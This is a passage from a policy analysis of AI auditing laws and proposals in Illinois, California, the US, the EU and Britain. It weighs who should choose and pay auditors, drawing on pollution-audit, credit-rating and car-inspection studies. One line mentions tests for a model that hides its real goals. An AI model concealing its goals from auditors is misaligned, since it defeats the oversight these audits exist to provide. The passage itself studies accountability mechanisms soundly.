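Summaries of the act disagree about whether the state receives the full audit report or a redacted copy. According to a California Assembly committee's July analysis, the Illinois attorney general has access to the full report. The law firm Cooley writes that the developer must provide "the audit report" to the state and mentions redaction only for the published copy. Levi and colleagues write that the state receives a redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) states that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

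The act's text supports both Levi and colleagues and DLA Piper. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Either office can ask for access to the report, but again "with redactions". The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

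The act also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes. The attorney general might be able to demand the full report as evidence in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. But a lawsuit usually starts with a suspicion, and a lenient report gives the state little reason to suspect anything. If the redactions cover the tests the auditor ran, the state will struggle to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

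#### What a bad report would cost

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so an honest audit report could lead to a fine. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's sales, which alone seems too little to make it push hard for a lenient auditor. Other consequences may cost more. Cooley warns developers that regulators could use audit reports to find their weaknesses, and that the reports could become evidence in lawsuits.

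All these penalties apply to developers. The act has none for an auditor that approves bad work. The attorney general could argue that a sham audit was never an "independent audit" and fine the developer for not having one, but the auditor could keep working for other clients.

### California regulates auditors but does not require audits

California took nearly the opposite approach with two laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. They regulate auditors but don't require any developer to hire one.

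SB 813, as signed, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by January 1, 2028 for designating IVOs. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and measures it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts and can stay independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for reasons that include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

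An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the fee may not depend on the result. The IVO must not rely on the company for its operations or management. As in Illinois, the developer can choose its IVO and use a different one next time.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its funding that affect its independence. This could help the state notice an IVO that depends too heavily on one developer. But the report does not have to include the IVO's audit results, and the law does not require the agency to repeat any of the IVO's work.

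Using an IVO is voluntary. The law also says an audit done to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A judge or jury can count the audit in the developer's favor, but the injured person can still win.

Under one early draft of SB 813 in the legislature's version history, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person could have overcome that presumption with evidence, so it was weaker than the full immunity in another early draft. The signed law includes neither protection, so Weil's objection does not apply to it. Developers therefore have less reason to seek any certificate, including an easy one. The law's well-regulated auditors may have few clients unless customers, insurers or other states start to require their work.

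#### A register of auditors

The second, broader law requires California to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the rule reaches well beyond the largest developers.

Registering is much easier than getting a license. An auditor gives its name, its certifications, the laws it audits against and a description of its procedures. It does not have to pass an exam, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement.

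The conflict-of-interest rules are more specific than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable fee alone does not count as one. It also may not audit a system or control that it materially helped to design or run. This second rule addresses a problem that Desai raises about the White House accord, under which a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then give them a favorable report.

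California weakened the bill's limits on auditors moving to and from clients before passing it. An earlier version barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. It also barred audits of any company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final law bars the individuals doing an audit from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while the audit is going on, so they can start negotiating the day after it ends. The law keeps a narrower form of the second ban. An audit firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the past 12 months, they had a significant role at the client in the matter being audited.

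Losing the ban matters because a job offer can reward leniency just as a repeat contract can. AI developers and small audit firms compete for the same experts, and developers often pay far more. An auditor who hopes to work at a developer next year may go easy on it even if the audit firm has nothing to gain.

Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The law also protects auditors' employees who report violations. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about these accountants.

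Auditors must keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years. This would make it possible to recheck an audit long afterward, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so. The agency relies mainly on complaints. A client that has just received a lenient report is unlikely to complain, so much will depend on whether employees and rivals do.

### Other American measures

The Connecticut pilot that Weil describes keeps some of the legal benefit that California dropped. DLA Piper reports that Virginia's new law, SB 384, only directs state officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible and what effects it would have.

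The American proposal closest to a regulatory market is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee IVOs, which large developers would hire to perform audits. It would therefore make audits compulsory, as Illinois does, with stronger control over who performs them, but developers would still choose their auditors.

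The bill looked unlikely to pass from the start. Hashim wrote in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats had signaled strong opposition because they did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections. House Republican leaders were reportedly also skeptical.

If a federal audit law passed, it could replace part of the Illinois system. The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, as long as that law also requires independent audits at least about as strict as those Illinois requires.

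#### The White House accord

The September 29 accord leaves nearly everything to the developers. Under the main terms quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

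The wording limits what the auditor has to examine. An auditor could confirm that a weak control works as the developer intended without asking whether the control should be stronger. Illinois has a similar problem because developers write their own frameworks, though its law at least lists the subjects a framework must cover.

The auditor may report to a committee of independent directors, which helps if executives want to hide a bad finding. But the committee is part of the developer, and the accord gives no outside body the right to see the report. Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and that the accord leaves open turning its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise summed up the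 day's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Of all the current measures, the accord depends most on auditors' reputations, because its auditors have no license that could be revoked and no regulator overseeing them. If they prove strict, that would be good evidence for the supporters' view, but someone would have to check their work to find out.

### Europe and Britain

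The European Union has long used private inspectors called notified bodies to approve risky products such as medical devices. National authorities designate and monitor them, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends this system to some "high-risk" uses of AI.

The EU's AI Act lets developers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products, including those used in hiring and education, assess their own systems. Notified bodies mainly assess AI in products that already need their approval, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. They do not approve general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which a separate EU office supervises. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

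The act makes one exception to client choice, for identification systems meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. When a notified body would otherwise have to assess such a system, a public authority assesses it instead.

A licensed inspector can fail without being lenient, as a medical device scandal in Europe showed. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone around the world. Its inspector, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, and the EU later required notified bodies to make unannounced visits and tightened its supervision of them. An AI developer could also prepare for an audit by changing what it shows the auditor, so surprise checks may be worth copying, though none of the American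 measures requires them.

Britain has decided to wait before regulating AI auditors, so clients there can for now hire whomever they like. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying professionals and accrediting audit firms, but judged that the field's standards were not mature enough for accreditation. Instead, it planned to bring together experts to write a voluntary code of ethics and work out what skills auditors need, with professional certification as a possible later step. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

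### How the measures compare

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who may audit | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from January 2028 | Developer | Developer | Anyone with demonstrated competence | Nobody directly |
| California SB 813 | Law, IVO rules due by January 2028 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | IVOs that the state designates | State agency, which can suspend an IVO |
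| California AB 1405 | Law, registration from January 2029 | Audited company | Audited company | Registered auditors | State agency, mainly after complaints |
| Connecticut pilot | Pilot program | Developer | Developer | Up to five approved IVOs | State, through approval |
| Virginia SB 384 | Law ordering a study | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Developer | Developer | Federally licensed IVOs | Federal government |
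| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Developer | Developer | Undefined | Nobody outside the developer |
| EU AI Act | Law, with a delay to the high-risk rules proposed | Developer, with exceptions for police and border systems | Developer | Notified bodies | National authorities |
| UK roadmap | Government plan, September 2025 | Client | Client | Anyone | Nobody yet |

Under all of these measures, the client normally chooses and pays the auditor. Legislators have concentrated on banning fees that depend on the audit's result. This is sensible but easy to get around, because a client can reward a favorable result with a repeat contract that the first contract doesn't mention.

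Europe's Digital Services Act of 2022 goes further while still letting the client choose its auditor. It requires the largest online platforms to hire and pay for independent yearly audits. A firm cannot take the job if it sold the platform related consulting services in the previous 12 months, and it cannot sell any for 12 months afterward. An auditor must also step down after ten years in a row. These rules limit the consulting income and long relationships that could make an auditor lenient, and Illinois could add them before its first audits in 2028.

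## The view that someone other than the developer should choose or pay the auditor

Some critics accept private audits of AI developers but don't want the developers to hire the auditors. This concern predates the current laws. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a US Commerce Department report, reported warnings that companies can capture the auditors they hire and favored more federal support for independent auditing.

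There are four main designs. The law could make developers buy liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to want strict audits. Developers could pay into a common pool that hires the auditors. A clearinghouse could accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Finally, a public body could do the audits itself or choose who does them.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who loses money after a wrong pass | How it could fail |
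|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer, which the developer chooses | Developer, through its premium | Insurer, up to what it can pay | Insurers underprice the risk, exclude it or withdraw |
| Industry pool | Pool's administrator | Developers, through contributions | Nobody directly | Developers put pressure on the pool |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through a fee | Auditor, if it loses its accreditation | Developers stay out, or the wrong expert gets the job |
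| Public body | Public body | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee | Nobody directly | Too few staff, or political pressure |

In theory, changing who chooses the auditor matters more than changing who pays. If a pool pays but each developer still picks its auditor, an honest auditor risks losing as much future income as before. If someone else picks, the auditor has little to lose by being honest, even if the developer pays. In the earlier example with five equal clients, an adverse finding added a 50% chance of losing a client worth $10 million. Suppose independent assignment cuts that to 5%. The expected cost of honesty then falls from $5 million to $500,000, and honesty becomes the more profitable choice once the chance of exposure reaches 0.8% instead of 8.3%.

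Researchers have tested assignment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, but there is little other evidence on how these designs work in practice. Brundage and colleagues discuss the problem in an appendix on "auditee pays" models. They see a significant risk that auditors who compete for developers' contracts will become rubber stamps, and they add that auditors may favor their clients unconsciously. Their alternatives include payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy and payment by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers because both want accurate results more than a satisfied client. But they found few studies of any of these models and recommend more research instead of choosing one. Their co-authors include Weil, Ball and staff of METR, Fathom and an AI insurance company, so they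 were unlikely to all agree on a model.

### Mandatory liability insurance

Weil wants the law to make AI developers carry insurance against harm they cause to others. An insurer would need to know how likely that harm is before setting a premium. It could employ the same specialists as an IVO, or hire an outside auditor, who would then answer to a company that loses money if the audit is wrong. The insurer has a reason to price the risk accurately, because it loses the customer if it charges too much and loses money on claims if it charges too little. Its money stays at risk throughout the policy, so it also has a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to demand fixes as a condition of coverage.

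Weil's example is car insurance. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, among other things. A pedestrian has no say in which car a driver buys, but the driver's insurer pays if the car hits someone. Insurance could therefore give someone a reason to care about harm to outsiders, which Weil thinks AI customers fail to do.

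Insurance has another advantage over an ordinary audit. A lenient auditor suffers only if somebody discovers the leniency, whereas an insurer pays whenever the developer is liable, even if nobody reexamines the audit. But this only works if victims can win in court. If the victim of a cyberattack can't prove which model the attacker used, for example, the insurer doesn't have to pay. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, count unsettled liability law among the obstacles to insuring AI.

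The developer would still choose its insurer. Weil expects competition to push insurers toward accurate prices, but it could also favor the insurer that most underestimates the risk. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss, which makes the fair premium $100 million before expenses. An insurer that charges $60 million will win the business and has a 60% chance of going ten years without a claim, so its managers could look very successful for most of their careers.

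Weil also argues that the government could oversee this system without AI expertise, because it would only set the minimum coverage and check that insurers are solvent and follow normal rules of conduct. This seems too optimistic, because a regulator can't tell whether an insurer has enough capital without some idea of how large the claims might be. It would still need some AI experts, though probably fewer than a regulator that polices IVOs.

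#### Insurers have little loss data

Weil argues that insurers have often covered new risks before they had much data, in reply to the usual objection that nobody has enough data to price catastrophic AI risk. They covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to insurance pools for nuclear reactors that had never melted down. An insurer can base its price on a model's computing power, its test results and how widely the developer deploys it, and charge more when there is little evidence. A developer could then lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine. Some insurers already cover smaller AI losses. Munich Re, for instance, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

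This is a good answer for moderate losses, but more data would not solve a further problem with AI. Tomei and colleagues point out that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses across whole industries at once. If 1,000 businesses each face a separate 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year, their insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million in total. If they all rely on one model with a 1% chance of failing everywhere, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails. Insuring the developer instead puts the same $10 billion into a single policy.

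A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification would let an insurance market emerge. Weil's plan partly reverses this order, with insurers creating the demand for good audits. The insurance and audit markets could grow together, but the first policies would rely on weak audits.

Insurers might also refuse to take part. They have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from some policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. In Australia, insurers pulled back from covering private building certifiers. Weil's law would require developers to buy insurance without requiring anyone to sell it. He accepts that high premiums may make some developers slow down or change course, and thinks this would show the system is working. But a government that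 wants its AI industry to grow may prefer to lower the required coverage.

On the speed of AI development, Weil notes that commercial insurance policies usually last one year and cover a whole company. A major change, such as a much larger training run or the public release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment. He suggests adding the insurance requirement to the FRONTIER Act. This bipartisan House bill from July 2026, the successor to the draft Great American AI Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs.

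#### Catastrophes that no insurer can pay for

Weil acknowledges that insurance does little about the most extreme risks. An insurer's expected loss from a disaster is

$$p \times \min(H, C)$$

where $p$ is the chance of the disaster, $H$ is the harm it does and $C$ is the most the insurer can pay. Once $H$ is larger than $C$, the insurer does not care how much larger it is.

Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its insurer can pay at most $20 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $20 million. An audit that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society and $10 million to the insurer, so the insurer would not pay $15 million for it. If the catastrophe is unlikely enough, it barely affects the premium. Weil concludes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than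 a paid auditor.

He proposes that insurers be required to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and that public officials monitor the risks that premiums leave out. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. If a disaster cost $60 billion and the developer and its insurer could pay only $20 billion, five other developers would owe $8 billion each. Developers would then have a strong interest in one another's safety. The government could also cover part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism, although a developer that expects public money to pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one.

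Weil's most unusual remedy is punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI model causes $5 million of damage in an incident that had one chance in 1,000 of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe. A court could charge the developer about $1 billion, the expected cost of the catastrophe. This would make developers care about extreme risks before a catastrophe happens, but courts would have to estimate probabilities that experts disagree widely about. It might also do little to make insurers stricter, because some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurance to cover punitive damages.

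Weil also argues that the same precautions often reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. Better protection against theft, for example, makes both small and catastrophic cyberattacks less likely. The argument is probably right about security and monitoring, but it is less clear that it applies to tests for dangers that have never caused an insured loss, such as a model that hides its real goals, and those tests may matter most.

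### Making auditors pay for the harm

Strict liability would more directly give auditors something to lose, because an auditor would pay for harm from a system it approved even if it was not careless. Some legal scholars have proposed versions of strict liability for credit-rating agencies and other financial "gatekeepers", private firms that can block misconduct by refusing to approve it. Courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and a client could not sign away the rights of outsiders who were harmed.

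In *AI Gatekeepers*, a European Corporate Governance Institute working paper, Langenbucher (2026) argues against extending strict liability to AI auditors. Accountants work with settled rules, while AI auditors must apply vague terms such as "fairness" to a technology that changes quickly. This would make lawsuits hard to predict and insurance expensive. An auditor also often sees only part of a system, so it may not be the party best placed to prevent the harm. If it had to pay for that harm anyway, it might protect itself by recommending costly and unnecessary precautions.

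The French breast implant scandal shows how unpredictable even ordinary liability can be. The EU's top court left it to national courts to decide whether TÜV Rheinland owed the victims compensation. German judges found that TÜV had met its obligations, while French courts found it negligent, although the conduct and the EU directive were the same.

Langenbucher still worries that auditors will be too lenient. She points out that start-up auditors have no reputation to lose and may find it rational to win clients with overly positive certificates. Established firms have reputations but may also want to sell consulting to the companies they audit. She proposes that auditors publish their methods and standards but give each developer only a score or certificate. Accreditation and independence rules would follow those for the EU's notified bodies.

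Her proposal would make auditors easier to compare, which could help them benefit from a reputation for strictness. But it would still let the developer choose and pay the auditor, and published methods would help a developer find the most lenient auditor as well as the best one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep some methods private so that developers can't prepare for the tests. Her argument against strict liability is convincing while standards are so unsettled, but it doesn't rule out liability for carelessness. The accountants whom Reynolds and Francis studied feared lawsuits, and that fear seems to have helped keep them honest.

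### A pool funded by developers

In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Each large developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. They note that large listed companies pay similar amounts for financial audits.

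The fund would set entry requirements for auditors, such as a record of attacking models to find their weaknesses, and would approve their methods. Auditors would have to switch developers after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and a developer that retaliated would face sanctions.

If a shared fund paid for audits, a single developer could no longer reward its auditor with another contract. But the fund would depend on the developers for money. If five of them contributed equally, one could threaten to withdraw a fifth of the budget after a harsh report. The developers might also all prefer gentle audits, and the fund would then face the same pressure to be lenient as an auditor hired by a developer. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the first money, which makes this worry more serious.

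A nonprofit administrator and seats for outsiders would help, but a compulsory levy would help more. US law makes listed companies fund the PCAOB, the board that inspects their auditors, so a company can't punish the board by withholding money. A levy would also stop developers from saving money by opting out. But it requires legislation, and one advantage of a voluntary fund is that developers could start it without any.

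### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them through an opt-in industry fee and assign them to audits. The clearinghouse would control money, as a pool does, and decide who may work as an auditor, as a licensing body does. A 2026 proposal in England would similarly introduce independent assignment in building control.

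An opt-in fee attracts the developers with the least to hide. A careless developer could stay out and hire its own auditor unless the law or its customers required an assigned one. A state that already requires audits, as Illinois does, could prevent this by also requiring assigned auditors.

A clearinghouse might also assign an auditor with the wrong expertise. AI auditors are specialized, and a group that is excellent at testing for biological risks may know little about how to protect a model from theft. A developer knows its own systems and might choose a better match. The clearinghouse could choose only from auditors qualified for each job, or assign a team. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where no single auditor has all the skills. But if only one group is qualified, the clearinghouse would have to assign that group.

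Developers would probably ask for the right to reject an auditor, perhaps because the auditor also works for a rival. That right has to be narrow, because a developer that can reject two of three qualified auditors without giving a reason has chosen the third.

Having a clearinghouse assign auditors removes a reward for leniency, but it can also remove the incentive to work carefully. An auditor that gets the same number of jobs however well it does them could save money by doing them badly. The clearinghouse would therefore need to back-check audits, and it could give more work to auditors who do well in those checks.

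An assigned auditor would still need the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to stay on good terms with the developer and keep their access to future models. This pressure can affect even an evaluator that takes no money from developers. A clearinghouse's auditors would therefore need a legal right of access, like the one in the Illinois act.

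### Audits by a public body

Recent proposals collected by the Center for Democracy and Technology include a single independent testing organization and a government body that would approve AI systems before release. A public body could also leave the testing to private firms and choose the firm, but this doesn't guarantee that the evaluator is independent. In 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale also sold training data to AI developers, and Meta bought almost half of the company a few months later.

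Someone also has to write the tests, and a lenient test can undo the benefit of a strict auditor. O'Brien, Chan and colleagues compare four options for who writes them: the government, the government working with contractors, outside groups funded by grants, or AI companies. Expertise often comes with a conflict of interest, because the companies know the most about their models and have the most to gain from an easy test. A public body could use private auditors but keep control of the most sensitive tests.

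The main practical objection is a shortage of staff. A panel in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* concluded that AI assurance as a whole has far too few resources. As of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart had substantially less. METR had between 21 and 50 employees.

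These numbers are less discouraging for the most advanced developers than for the whole industry. Six teams of ten could give each signatory of the White House accord its own public audit team, though the auditors would have to be very good and the government might struggle to match private salaries. A body that only assigned auditors could be much smaller. Insurers and pools would also face the shortage of experts, because they would recruit from the same small group.

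Political pressure may be harder to fix than staffing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes requests for staff at CAISSI, the US government's AI testing center, to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. An administration could pressure such a body to help a favored company or hurt a critic without changing any rule.

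The Federation of American Scientists' memo partly anticipates this. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and it favors having government oversee private auditors instead of testing models itself. But a federal clearinghouse that assigns the auditors could face the same pressure. A private nonprofit with fixed funding and published assignment rules would be harder to influence, and choosing at random among qualified auditors would leave officials fewer decisions to influence.

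## Does choosing and paying one's own inspector cause leniency?

Assigning auditors or paying them from a pool will help only if inspectors are lenient because their clients choose and pay them. Building failures can't show whether this is the cause, because client choice, client payment and competition were usually all present at once. Studies of pollution audits, car inspections and credit ratings come closer to isolating a cause.

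### A trial that removed both choice and payment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they hire and pay. Almost nobody checked the reports, though the system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that typically cost around $800 to do properly, and some people in the industry said a report could be bought for $200.

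Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a randomized trial with the state regulator. It covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to this kind of audit. About half kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the trial changed the rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
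- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between $700 and $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Toward the end of the trial, the same engineers also made surprise back-checks at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports under each system with the plants' actual pollution.

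The problem is clearest in the readings for airborne particles. Auditors hired by the plants reported that only 7% of plants were over the legal limit and 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, 59% of plants were over the limit and 19% were just below it.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks showed no such cluster and more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. If the cluster had an innocent explanation, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply or the government setting a limit that most plants could barely meet, the back-checks would have shown it too. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors often invented a number that would narrowly pass, which was cheaper than measuring and probably less suspicious than an excellent result.

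Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Lack of skill can't explain the difference, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned them to the plant. When the comparison also uses the back-checks, the difference for these firms is in the same direction but less certain.

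Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator rarely cut off a plant's power unless it was far over the limit. Part of the reduction comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

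#### Why the trial can't credit any one change

The trial changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and whether anyone checked the work. The higher fee alone could have mattered, since the lower fee of $480 does not cover an audit that costs $800. But an auditor who only wanted to save money could have invented failing numbers as easily as passing ones, so the false passes still suggest leniency.

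Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to work. If plants choose and pay their inspectors, those with a reputation for leniency still win business, even when someone back-checks their work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the tests. This reasoning makes sense, but it remains theoretical because their sample was too small to test each change separately.

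The trial gives two clues about the effect of checking, though neither comes from random assignment and something else could have changed at the same time. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants with assigned auditors, with no similar rise at the other plants. The method of assignment and the source of payment had not changed. There was also tentative evidence that auditors hired by plants became more accurate after a back-check of their recent work, which supports the view that oversight can improve audits even when clients choose and pay their auditors.

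The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Roughly 30% of plants in both groups failed to file a report in a given year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost around $1,300 per plant, including cleanup, and tentatively value the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300.

### Changing only who pays

Credit ratings are a rare case where the payer changed and the inspector stayed the same. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had already done.

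*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While investors were paying S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once issuers were paying instead, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weak.

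This looks like leniency, but a higher rating can also be a more accurate one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Access to information may be part of the reason. Agencies use a company's private information only if the company pays them, according to Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

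Both findings could be right. Better information may have improved the quality of S&P's ratings overall, even if S&P favored its most valuable clients. Private information could explain why ratings rose for weak companies, whose prospects may be hardest to judge from public accounts, but it is a weaker explanation for why they rose where S&P expected higher fees. Since the evidence comes from one switch by one agency, anything else that affected S&P but not Moody's around 1974 could have influenced the result.

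Duflo and colleagues cite a later study, by Strobl and Xia in 2011, that found a similar pattern. It compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers had more business at stake.

Removing client payment doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to be accurate. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business. But he rejects the assumption that removing this incentive alone would make ratings more accurate. The Gujarat trial doesn't contradict him, because it added back-checks and a bonus for accuracy when it stopped plants from paying their auditors directly.

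### When more competitors mean more passes

The largest study of competition between inspectors concerns car emissions tests. New York State requires these tests regularly and licenses private garages to do them. Drivers choose the garage and pay a fee that the state fixes at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The fee matters less to the garage than the repair work that may follow. Servicing and repairing a typical Jeep might cost $2,200 a year, and a garage could hope to earn some of that by keeping the driver happy.

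*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles of a garage raised its pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the neighborhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that each extra competitor led a garage to pass roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

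Several details suggest that this was leniency. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Competition had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of cars from before 2001 by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer cars, whose faults were harder to hide. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks. The test allowed two incomplete self-checks for the older cars and only one for the newer ones.

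Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. More neighbors did not raise pass rates there, which fits the leniency explanation. But the estimates imply that pass rates at these garages fell by about 0.8 points per neighbor, roughly nine times the main effect and in the opposite direction. Garages in crowded areas may therefore differ in ways unrelated to competition. Bennett and colleagues caution that their results do not prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

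They describe new garages as leading a "race to the bottom" because pass rates rose faster with competition at new garages than at established ones. That describes how new garages responded to competition better than how lenient they were. A new garage with no neighbors had a pass rate almost a point below that of an established garage. On their estimates, it would need five neighbors to become the more lenient of the two, and the average garage had fewer than two. The study also mostly compares places with more and fewer competitors, so it doesn't show that leniency in New York grew over time.

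Competition from close neighbors explains about 39,000 extra passes over four years, or about 2% of the cars that failed. The true effect is probably larger, because drivers can travel farther than 0.2 miles and the first competitor seems to matter about three times as much as the average one. But earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, of an older test that was easier to cheat on, estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. So leniency may be a large problem even where competition adds little to it.

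Licensing did not prevent leniency. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of garages in 2010, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

#### Disputed evidence from bond ratings

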